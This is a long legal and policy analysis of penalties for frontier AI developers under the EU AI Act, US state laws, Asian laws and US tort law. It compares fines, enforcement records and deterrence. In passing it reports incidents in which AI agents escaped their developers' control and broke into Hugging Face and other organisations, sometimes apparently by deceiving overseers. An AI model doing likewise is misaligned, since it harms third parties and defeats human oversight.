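Article 101 does not specify whether the "preceding financial year" is the one before the decision or the one before the breach. EU competition law, which has a similar cap, uses the year before the decision. If the same applies here, a slow investigation raises the maximum fine for a growing company, and a developer planning in 2026 should consider its turnover in 2027 or 2028. A company whose sales collapsed after an accident would face a lower maximum, even though its accident may have been the most serious.

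The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined more than its turnover for the whole year.

### Why banned practices carry a higher maximum

The Act's heaviest fines are for practices it bans. Under Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, these fines can reach 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. Banned systems include those that infer employees' emotions at work and, from 2 December 2026, those that generate child sexual abuse material. Most other breaches involving AI systems carry fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, and misleading the authorities about a system carries a fine of up to 1 per cent.

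Under a 7 per cent maximum, the invented developer could lose $2.1 billion. A chance of punishment just under 10 per cent would then make the safeguard worth its cost, compared with 22 per cent under the lower maximum. Christoph points out that the maximum for models is also below the 6 per cent in the EU's law on online platforms and the 4 per cent in its data protection law.

The recital on fines for model providers, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for "appropriate levels of fines" without explaining the choice of 3 per cent. The most likely explanation is that lawmakers ranked breaches by how wrongful they thought the conduct was. Breaking a ban means doing something no company may do, whereas building a capable model is lawful and a developer is at fault only if it takes too little care. The duty to reduce systemic risk is also vague, and a very high fine for breaching it might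 lead companies to keep useful models out of Europe.

This ranking is hard to defend as a way of deterring dangerous development. An employer's use of emotion-reading software can bring a fine more than twice as high, relative to turnover, as a failure to guard against a biological or nuclear incident. The second breach could do far more harm and may be harder to detect, and both are reasons for a larger fine. The power to withdraw a model partly makes up for the smaller fine, but withdrawal stops only future sales, and the company keeps what it has already gained.

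The two articles also differ in what the authorities consider when setting the fine. For AI systems, Article 99's list includes the damage to victims, the money the company gained or saved, how well it cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. Article 101's shorter list contains none of these. The savings matter most for deterrence, and the Commission could still count them because its fines have to deter. But under Article 101, a developer has no assurance that reporting its own breach would lower the fine.

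Small companies also face lower maximum fines under Article 99, where their cap is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. The start-up with €10 million in sales would risk at most €300,000 for a breach in the 3 per cent tier, compared with €15 million under Article 101.

### Unreleased models and the Hugging Face break-in

The size of the fine is irrelevant if the Act does not cover the model. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI was testing internally, and lawyers could interpret the Act either way on whether its duties apply to such a model.

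On the narrow reading, the duties do not apply to the research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the recital on this point, which adds that the company must comply once the model reaches the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. OpenAI has since locked away the research model's weights, and the duties would never apply if it never releases the model.

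The wide reading starts from Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty can begin before release.

The European Commission's guidance *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts a model as on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses can be exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also applies the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. If OpenAI's agents were a system in service, the research model would count as on the market even though no customer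 had used it.

For this model, the narrow reading is stronger. The Act treats a company's own use of a system as putting it into service only when the use is in the EU and serves the system's intended purpose. An American company's tests of a prototype may meet neither condition. The wording on development also fits the narrow reading, since a company could have to examine the risks of development and then answer for that work when it releases the model. The wide reading is more convincing when a developer regularly uses an unreleased model in Europe, for example to write the software behind its products.

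The Commission would have a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI had already released Sol, so if it offered the model in the EU, Article 55 applied. The agents' behaviour involved a cyberattack and a loss of control, both risks that providers must address. To show negligence, the Commission could cite the warnings OpenAI missed and the monitoring software it left off. OpenAI could answer that the agents were part of a research exercise, and that a limited break-in at one American company was not a systemic risk for the EU.

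Timing is another obstacle, because the Commission could not yet impose fines when the break-in happened. OpenAI could object that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive, even though the duties had applied for almost a year. That objection would not apply to its conduct since August. As the provider of Sol, OpenAI must answer the Commission's questions about its compliance, and a misleading answer would be a new breach, subject to the same 3 per cent maximum fine.

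Even on the wide reading, a ban on sales would have done little to prevent the attack. The research model was running in OpenAI's own test environment, and a developer can continue testing a model there while the Commission keeps it off the market. To change how OpenAI ran its tests, the Commission would have needed to order safeguards for the testing. Article 93 allows such an order only after an evaluation of the model.

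## How often large fines are imposed, paid and obeyed

In the safeguard example, the safeguard was worth its cost only if the developer faced at least a 22 per cent chance of the full 3 per cent fine. Nobody can yet estimate the real chance for AI models. By early December 2026, four months after its fining power began, the Commission had not fined any model developer or announced formal proceedings against one. But the EU has fined technology companies under older laws for years, and that record is the best guide to what a developer should expect.

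### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already written to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) dates her post to the last weekend of August.

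The Office wrote to two groups of companies. One group, made up of some developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every such developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

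More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, they had not published a summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. A missing summary is easy to prove, so the first fine under the Act could well concern copyright and have little to do with dangerous development.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that in October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests.

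In November, the Commission asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis would test whether the Act's safety duties apply to a model before its release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue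 that the research exemption prevents them from applying that early.

The Office has few people for this work. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was already hiring another 38 people, but Soares says those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for early enforcement, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

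A team of that size can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but both cases began with widely reported incidents. A developer that quietly leaves out a safeguard and has no accident gives the Office much less evidence to work from. It is probably much less likely to be punished than a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's servers.

The new powers should at least shorten the EU's wait for access to models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU asked for months to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Since August, refusing an evaluation has been an offence in itself.

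### How close earlier fines came to the maximum

Three EU laws allow comparable fines. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data since 2018. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and business users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and the Commission enforces it against the largest ones.

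The table lists some of the largest fines alongside the legal maximum, with an older competition case for comparison. The shares are approximate and are based on each company's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision.

| Law and maximum | Company and year | Fine | Share of turnover | Opening to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 4% | Meta, 2023 | €1.2bn | 1.1% | 33 months |
| GDPR, 4% | Amazon, 2021 | €746m | 0.2% | 38 months from the complaint |
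| DMA, 10% | Google, 2026 | €890m | under 0.3% | 28 months |
| DMA, 10% | Apple, 2025 | €500m | 0.15% | 13 months |
| DMA, 10% | Meta, 2025 | €200m | 0.14% | 13 months |
| DSA, 6% | X, 2025 | €120m | no public accounts | 24 months |
| Competition law, 10% | Google (Android), 2018 | €4.34bn | 4.5% | 39 months |

In the most recent decision, on 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers (Taştan Sevinç, 2026, *EU Commission fines Google $1.02B over Digital Markets Act breaches*). Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) calls the total the largest imposed on one company under the DMA. The total is about one day of Alphabet's worldwide sales. The maximum is 10 per cent of turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated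 breaches, according to Outlook India's *Power Play*, so Google's fines were less than a thirtieth of the maximum for a first breach.

Now suppose the Commission used the same fractions of its maximum against the invented developer, whose largest possible fine is $900 million:

- At the fraction in the Android case, 45 per cent, the fine would be about $400 million. The $200 million safeguard would pay only if the chance of punishment were about a half.
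- At the fraction in Meta's GDPR case, the fine would be about $250 million, and the chance would have to be about 80 per cent.
- At the fraction in Google's DMA case, the fine would be under $27 million. The developer would leave the safeguard out even if it were certain to be caught.

The Commission might impose a larger share of a 3 per cent maximum than of a 10 per cent one, so these figures are not forecasts. But they come from some of the largest fines on record, and a developer that budgets for the full 3 per cent is assuming a fine at the legal maximum, which none of these companies has received.

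Delay matters less. If a company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a $900 million fine due in 28 months is equivalent to paying about $720 million today. The greater problem is that a frontier developer may have replaced the model several times before the decision.

### Payment and appeals

Ireland supervises Meta, TikTok and several other large companies under the GDPR because they have their European headquarters there. Its regulator can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal delays that. Irish newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the regulator had collected roughly €20 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed since 2020. Luxembourg imposed Amazon's fine, and a first court there took until March 2025 to uphold it.

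The Commission is better at collecting its fines. A company that appeals a Commission fine must normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Commission also imposes the AI Act's fines on model developers, so collection of those fines should follow this pattern more closely than the Irish one.

About €6.5 billion of the €8.25 billion that the European Commission fined Google in three competition cases, or 79 per cent, has survived in court so far. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* reports that a €2.42 billion fine over shopping results stands, and that the EU's General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over Google's AdSense advertising business, a ruling the Commission has appealed. The General Court also cut the Android fine from €4.343 billion to €4.125 billion in 2022, and Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026, eight years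 after the original decision. Appeals have therefore reduced the fines much less than the Commission's own restraint in setting them did.

### Threats from Washington

The American government objects to these fines. After the Commission announced the Google decision, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. The Next Web adds that he threatened "substantial" tariffs. He had made a similar threat in September 2025, when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X under the DSA, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States.

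*The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) mentions reports that the Commission delayed the Google decision because it feared Trump's reaction. EU officials denied that trade had affected the timing. The threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google, but they may have made the fine smaller or later. Nobody outside the Commission can know what it would have done without them.

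Even a small effect could change a developer's decision. If political pressure reduced the chance of the full fine from 30 to 20 per cent, the safeguard in the example would no longer be worth its cost. An American developer can also ask its own government for help, which may cost less than a safeguard. The pressure could ease because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, though trade policy still depends heavily on the president. The EU hopes the election result will make an international agreement on AI easier, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

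### Whether fines change conduct

One of the largest fines in EU history did not end the dispute over how Google treats its own services in search results. The Commission opened its first case on the issue in 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. The EU then banned such favouritism in the DMA, and in 2026 the Commission found that Google was still giving its own services better treatment. The comparison is imperfect, because the DMA covers more services and Google had redesigned its results in the meantime.

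More recently, Google has moved further towards compliance. IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026) reports that the company began testing new search layouts before the July decision, and that the Commission called this "substantial progress". Google had 60 days to comply. After that, according to Xinhua, each day of delay could bring a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover in the previous financial year, which works out at about €49 million. At that rate, a delay of less than three weeks would cost as much as the fine. The AI Act does not clearly provide for daily penalties on model developers, so the Commission may not be able to put this kind of pressure on them.

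A single case cannot show whether a fine or something else changed a company's behavior. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward compared water pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills before and after a state's regulator fined a mill. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, because they concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

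For frontier AI, this suggests that imposing a first fine matters a good deal more than the size of that fine, since every rival will read the decision. It also suggests that letters and dialogues may achieve little until a regulator has followed one with a fine. But a mill regularly measures its discharge and compares it with a limit in its permit, whereas a developer deciding how far to reduce the risk of a cyberattack has no such limit and may be unsure what a rival's fine means for its own conduct. The state regulators also chose whom to fine and when, rather than fining at random, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

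For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran a 20-week experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for collecting a child at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

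One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now felt they were paying for the service. This applies poorly to companies, which already weigh legal penalties as a cost, although it could affect engineers who think of safety as a duty. The paper's other explanation, which fits companies better, is that parents hadn't known how the centre would react if they kept coming late, and they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild. Similarly, a developer with $30 billion in annual sales that had feared losing the European market could learn from a first AI Act fine of $20 million that it can continue for less than a day's revenue.

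Companies also become less afraid of penalties when none follow. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of the year, the overall reduction had disappeared. It lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely.

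The rebound came before the first large GDPR fine, which France imposed on Google in January 2019. The study can't prove that websites relaxed because they had seen no big fines. Some may have found lawful ways to bring suppliers back. But the pattern is consistent with that explanation, and the AI Office is now in a similar period. Developers that prepared carefully for August 2026 will be watching whether the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries lead to a decision. The Office has only a few companies to supervise, so it can give all of them the close attention that seems to have made the difference for advertising.

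### Does an order to withdraw a model deter more?

Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-backup company Veeam, expects the first year of AI Act enforcement to bring more corrective orders than major fines. He also argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. He gives no figures, but some can be taken from the safeguard example.

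A six-month withdrawal would cost the invented developer $3 billion in European revenue. If half of that would have been profit, the developer would lose $1.5 billion. Weijdema is right on these numbers, because a 13 per cent chance of such an order would make the $200 million safeguard worthwhile, whereas the maximum fine would need a 22 per cent chance.

This result depends on the withdrawal lasting six months, and a developer can usually end a withdrawal sooner by fixing the fault. If it could install the safeguard in a month, it would lose only $250 million in profit, and the chance of an order would have to be 80 per cent to deter it. An order therefore gives a company a strong reason to comply once the Commission has caught it, but a much weaker reason to comply beforehand. A fine does not shrink when the developer fixes the fault quickly, because it punishes the developer for the months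 when the safeguard was missing.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding age checks, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority did not impose its €15 million fine until December 2024. The order changed OpenAI's conduct in four weeks, but the authority had also threatened a fine for disobeying it, and the changes cost little compared with abandoning or retraining a model.

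Apple also kept its main AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after their American release, and blamed the DMA. Holding back a new feature costs less than withdrawing a product from paying customers, but Apple's delay suggests that some developers would accept a short exclusion from Europe rather than change a model they sell everywhere else.

The Commission would have to be willing to give the order. Virkkunen has said that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges the EU to go as far as removing models from the market if the information requests warrant it. But withdrawing a leading model would disrupt European businesses and would probably anger Washington more than a fine would.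 If developers believe that the Commission would use the power only after a disaster, the power gives them little extra reason to be careful beforehand.

Withdrawal also costs the company no revenue when the model has no customers, as with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If the Act applies to such a model, a fine would still be a percentage of the company's total sales.

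## Penalties in American and Asian AI laws

American states cap penalties at fixed sums rather than a percentage of sales. In California, New York and Illinois, the cap for a first violation is $1 million. The hypothetical developer, with $30 billion in yearly sales, takes in that much in about 18 minutes.

### What the three state laws punish

The California Legislature acted first with its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,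 2026).

The laws share most of their wording. They cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. Illinois postpones this duty, and the audits, until January 2028. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

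In all three states, a large developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a document the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

Illinois also penalizes developers for failing to have the required audit done. California's maximum penalty is $1 million for every violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first. In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, by suing the developer.

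New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their acts. California's law has no such bar, as Wilson Sonsini points out, and it lets safety staff sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. All three laws leave other legal claims intact, so a company could still sue for negligence if an AI agent damaged its servers.

None of these laws would require the hypothetical developer to install its $200 million safeguard. Omitting the safeguard would be a violation if the developer had promised it in its framework, but would probably break no rule if the framework never mentioned it. The developer could also promise the safeguard and later drop it, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that promises little therefore faces less legal risk than one that promises a lot, although customers and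 journalists can read how little it promised. The EU's Article 55, by contrast, requires developers to reduce systemic risk whatever they have promised.

The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models. A developer's framework must cover its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack could therefore fall under California's law if OpenAI used enough computing power to train it. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework but left it switched off, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

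It is less certain whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out, but OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would escape. When an incident must be reported, California gives developers 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

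### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, including foreign companies whose work affects Korean users. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have extra safety duties. The science ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required Korean representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach.

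Under Korea's AI act, a developer that neglects its safety duties faces no fine until it has also ignored an order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The act does not create its own damages claim, so injured people must rely on Korea's general civil law.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses of AI and issue guidance and advice. A company that ignored the advice might suffer bad publicity, and Japan's other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, would still apply to it.

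### How many violations equal one EU fine

The table compares the maximum penalties for the hypothetical developer. The last column shows how many violations, each penalized at the maximum, would add up to the EU's $900 million.

| Law | Maximum | Share of turnover | Violations to reach $900m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 3% | 1 |
| California, SB 53 | $1m each | 0.003% | 900 |
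| New York, RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m each | 0.003%, then 0.01% | 301 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1m, then $3m each | 0.003%, then 0.01% | 301 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30m won (about $20,000) | 0.00007% | about 45,000 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | None | None |

A developer that broke each of the three state laws once would owe at most $3 million. For the $200 million safeguard to be worth its cost, the developer would have to be certain of receiving the maximum fine for each of 200 violations a year in California, or 68 in New York.

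A fixed sum also becomes a smaller share of revenue as a company grows. $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and about 0.0003 per cent for Alphabet. Even the smallest company that these penalties cover would face a maximum at least fifteen times higher in the EU.

### Why legislators chose small penalties

The state laws mainly require disclosure. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent. A small penalty can be enough to make reporting consistent. If a required report costs $100,000 to prepare, a $1 million penalty makes it worth publishing if the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent, and a missing report is easy to notice.

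The same penalty is a much weaker incentive to report an incident when disclosure could cost the developer a lot of money. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million in sales if news of an incident gets out. A $1 million penalty would not persuade it to risk reporting the incident, even if it were sure to be caught hiding it. The states reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from their public records laws, but the exemption helps only if the developer trusts that its report will stay confidential.

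California's $500 million threshold already addresses another argument against large penalties, that they could crush small firms. The legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the main penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, though they must still publish basic information and report incidents. Legislators could therefore have charged large developers a percentage of revenue without costing start-ups anything. However, a well-funded laboratory with a very dangerous model and few sales would also escape the penalty. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may one day pose serious risks and that the state may then need another law.

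Politics better explains the low sums. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. New York's legislature first passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. At those rates, 31 violations would have matched the EU maximum. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the text was softened under pressure from the technology industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final amendment cut both maximums by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold.

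The Illinois bill, SB 315, met less opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and it passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, the Daily Herald reported. The companies may consider the duties sensible and already carry them out. Their support also fits the critics' view that the penalties are a minor cost for the largest firms. In either case, a law that passes gives the state documents and incident reports it would not otherwise have, and legislators can raise the penalties later.

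The Illinois audits could make a small penalty more effective by raising the chance that the state discovers a violation. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report, with sensitive parts removed. But even if a penalty were certain, it would be only $1 million, so most of the pressure would come from customers, investors and reporters who read that a company had broken its own safety promises. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster.

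### Counting by violation or by day

The totals above depend on what counts as one violation, which none of the three state laws defines. Suppose the invented developer promised its safeguard for two models and left it out of both for a year. An attorney general could count this as one violation (one broken framework), two (one for each model) or 730 (one for each model on each day). In California, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, $2 million or $730 million. In New York and Illinois, the daily count would raise the maximum to almost $2.2 billion, more than twice the EU's.

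A developer has little reason to plan for the highest figure. The laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, and a judge may hesitate to multiply a $1 million cap by 730 days when the legislature did not mention a daily penalty. New York and Illinois can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating there without filing a statement of its owners, offices and contact details, which suggests that legislators did not intend a daily rate for the other violations.

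An explicit daily penalty of $1 million would be a much greater threat. A violation that lasted a year would cost up to $365 million, and the safeguard would be worth its cost if the chance of paying that sum were above 55 per cent. After five years the penalty would reach about $1.8 billion, well above what the developer would have saved by omitting the safeguard, whereas a single fine under the AI Act could be less than that saving.

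A daily penalty adds up like this only if it accrues from the day the violation begins. If it accrues from the day the authorities notify the company, a developer that fixes the fault within a month pays at most about $30 million. Like an order to withdraw a model, the penalty then gives the developer little reason to comply before the authorities act.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Licensed independent auditors would have checked each large developer every six months, twice as often as in Illinois, with full access to its records, staff and systems. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also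 includes a daily penalty.

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into 11 bills. Obernolte introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits among the bill's requirements, which vary with the developer's size. The $1 million daily penalty and the six-month audits come from the June draft, and the final terms may differ.

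The main dispute has been over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As introduced, section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

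On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that makes the federal rules a minimum. States could keep or pass laws that protect people more than the federal act does, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether a higher penalty for the same violation would count as more protection.

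For deterrence, the size of the federal penalty matters at least as much as preemption. A federal law that replaced the state penalties with $1 million a day would threaten developers more than the three states do now. If it replaced them with a small fixed sum, no state could make up the difference. Under a federal minimum, New York could perhaps return to its original penalties of $10 million and $30 million. A developer that failed to report an incident might then owe penalties to several states as well as the federal government.

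The technology industry wants a single national standard because it expects differing state laws to be costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, not only the three frontier safety laws, which are so similar that one framework could satisfy most of their requirements. All three also let a developer meet at least the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

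Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

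## How a damages claim against a developer works in the United States

The state laws on frontier AI cap penalties at a few million dollars per violation, but injured people can still sue a developer for their whole loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that act on their own.

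Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case, so nobody can be sure how a court will treat a kind of harm it has never considered.

### What the claimant has to prove

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law allows damages.

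A company whose work creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury usually owes a duty of care to the people it might hurt. The duty is much narrower for emotional injury and for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Ramakrishnan imagines a model working as a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer could sue a human salesman for fraud but cannot sue the model. The developer did not intend the fraud, and under ordinary negligence law it owes the customer no duty to prevent this kind of loss. The customer may therefore have no one to recover the money from, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem".

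It is also unclear whether developers have a duty to prevent misuse by their customers. American courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a stranger's crypto wallet. The theft would not have happened without the model, but he thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay for it merely for releasing a model that teaches well. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. A developer that left out a cheap safeguard against an obvious crime would be much harder to excuse.

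Breach is hard to prove because frontier AI has few settled safety standards. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. This is also the test for whether society gains from a safeguard. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $200 million a year and prevented an average of $500 million in harm, so leaving it out would be negligent.

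A real jury would not know the probabilities. If the developer's expert convinced the jury that the safeguard reduced the yearly risk by 0.03 percentage points rather than 0.1, the safeguard would prevent only $150 million of harm on average, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Lawyers therefore tend to rely on what other companies do, but there are only a few frontier developers and their practices differ. The safety frameworks that California requires may help because, if a developer promised a safeguard in its framework and then left it out, the claimant could use that as evidence of carelessness.

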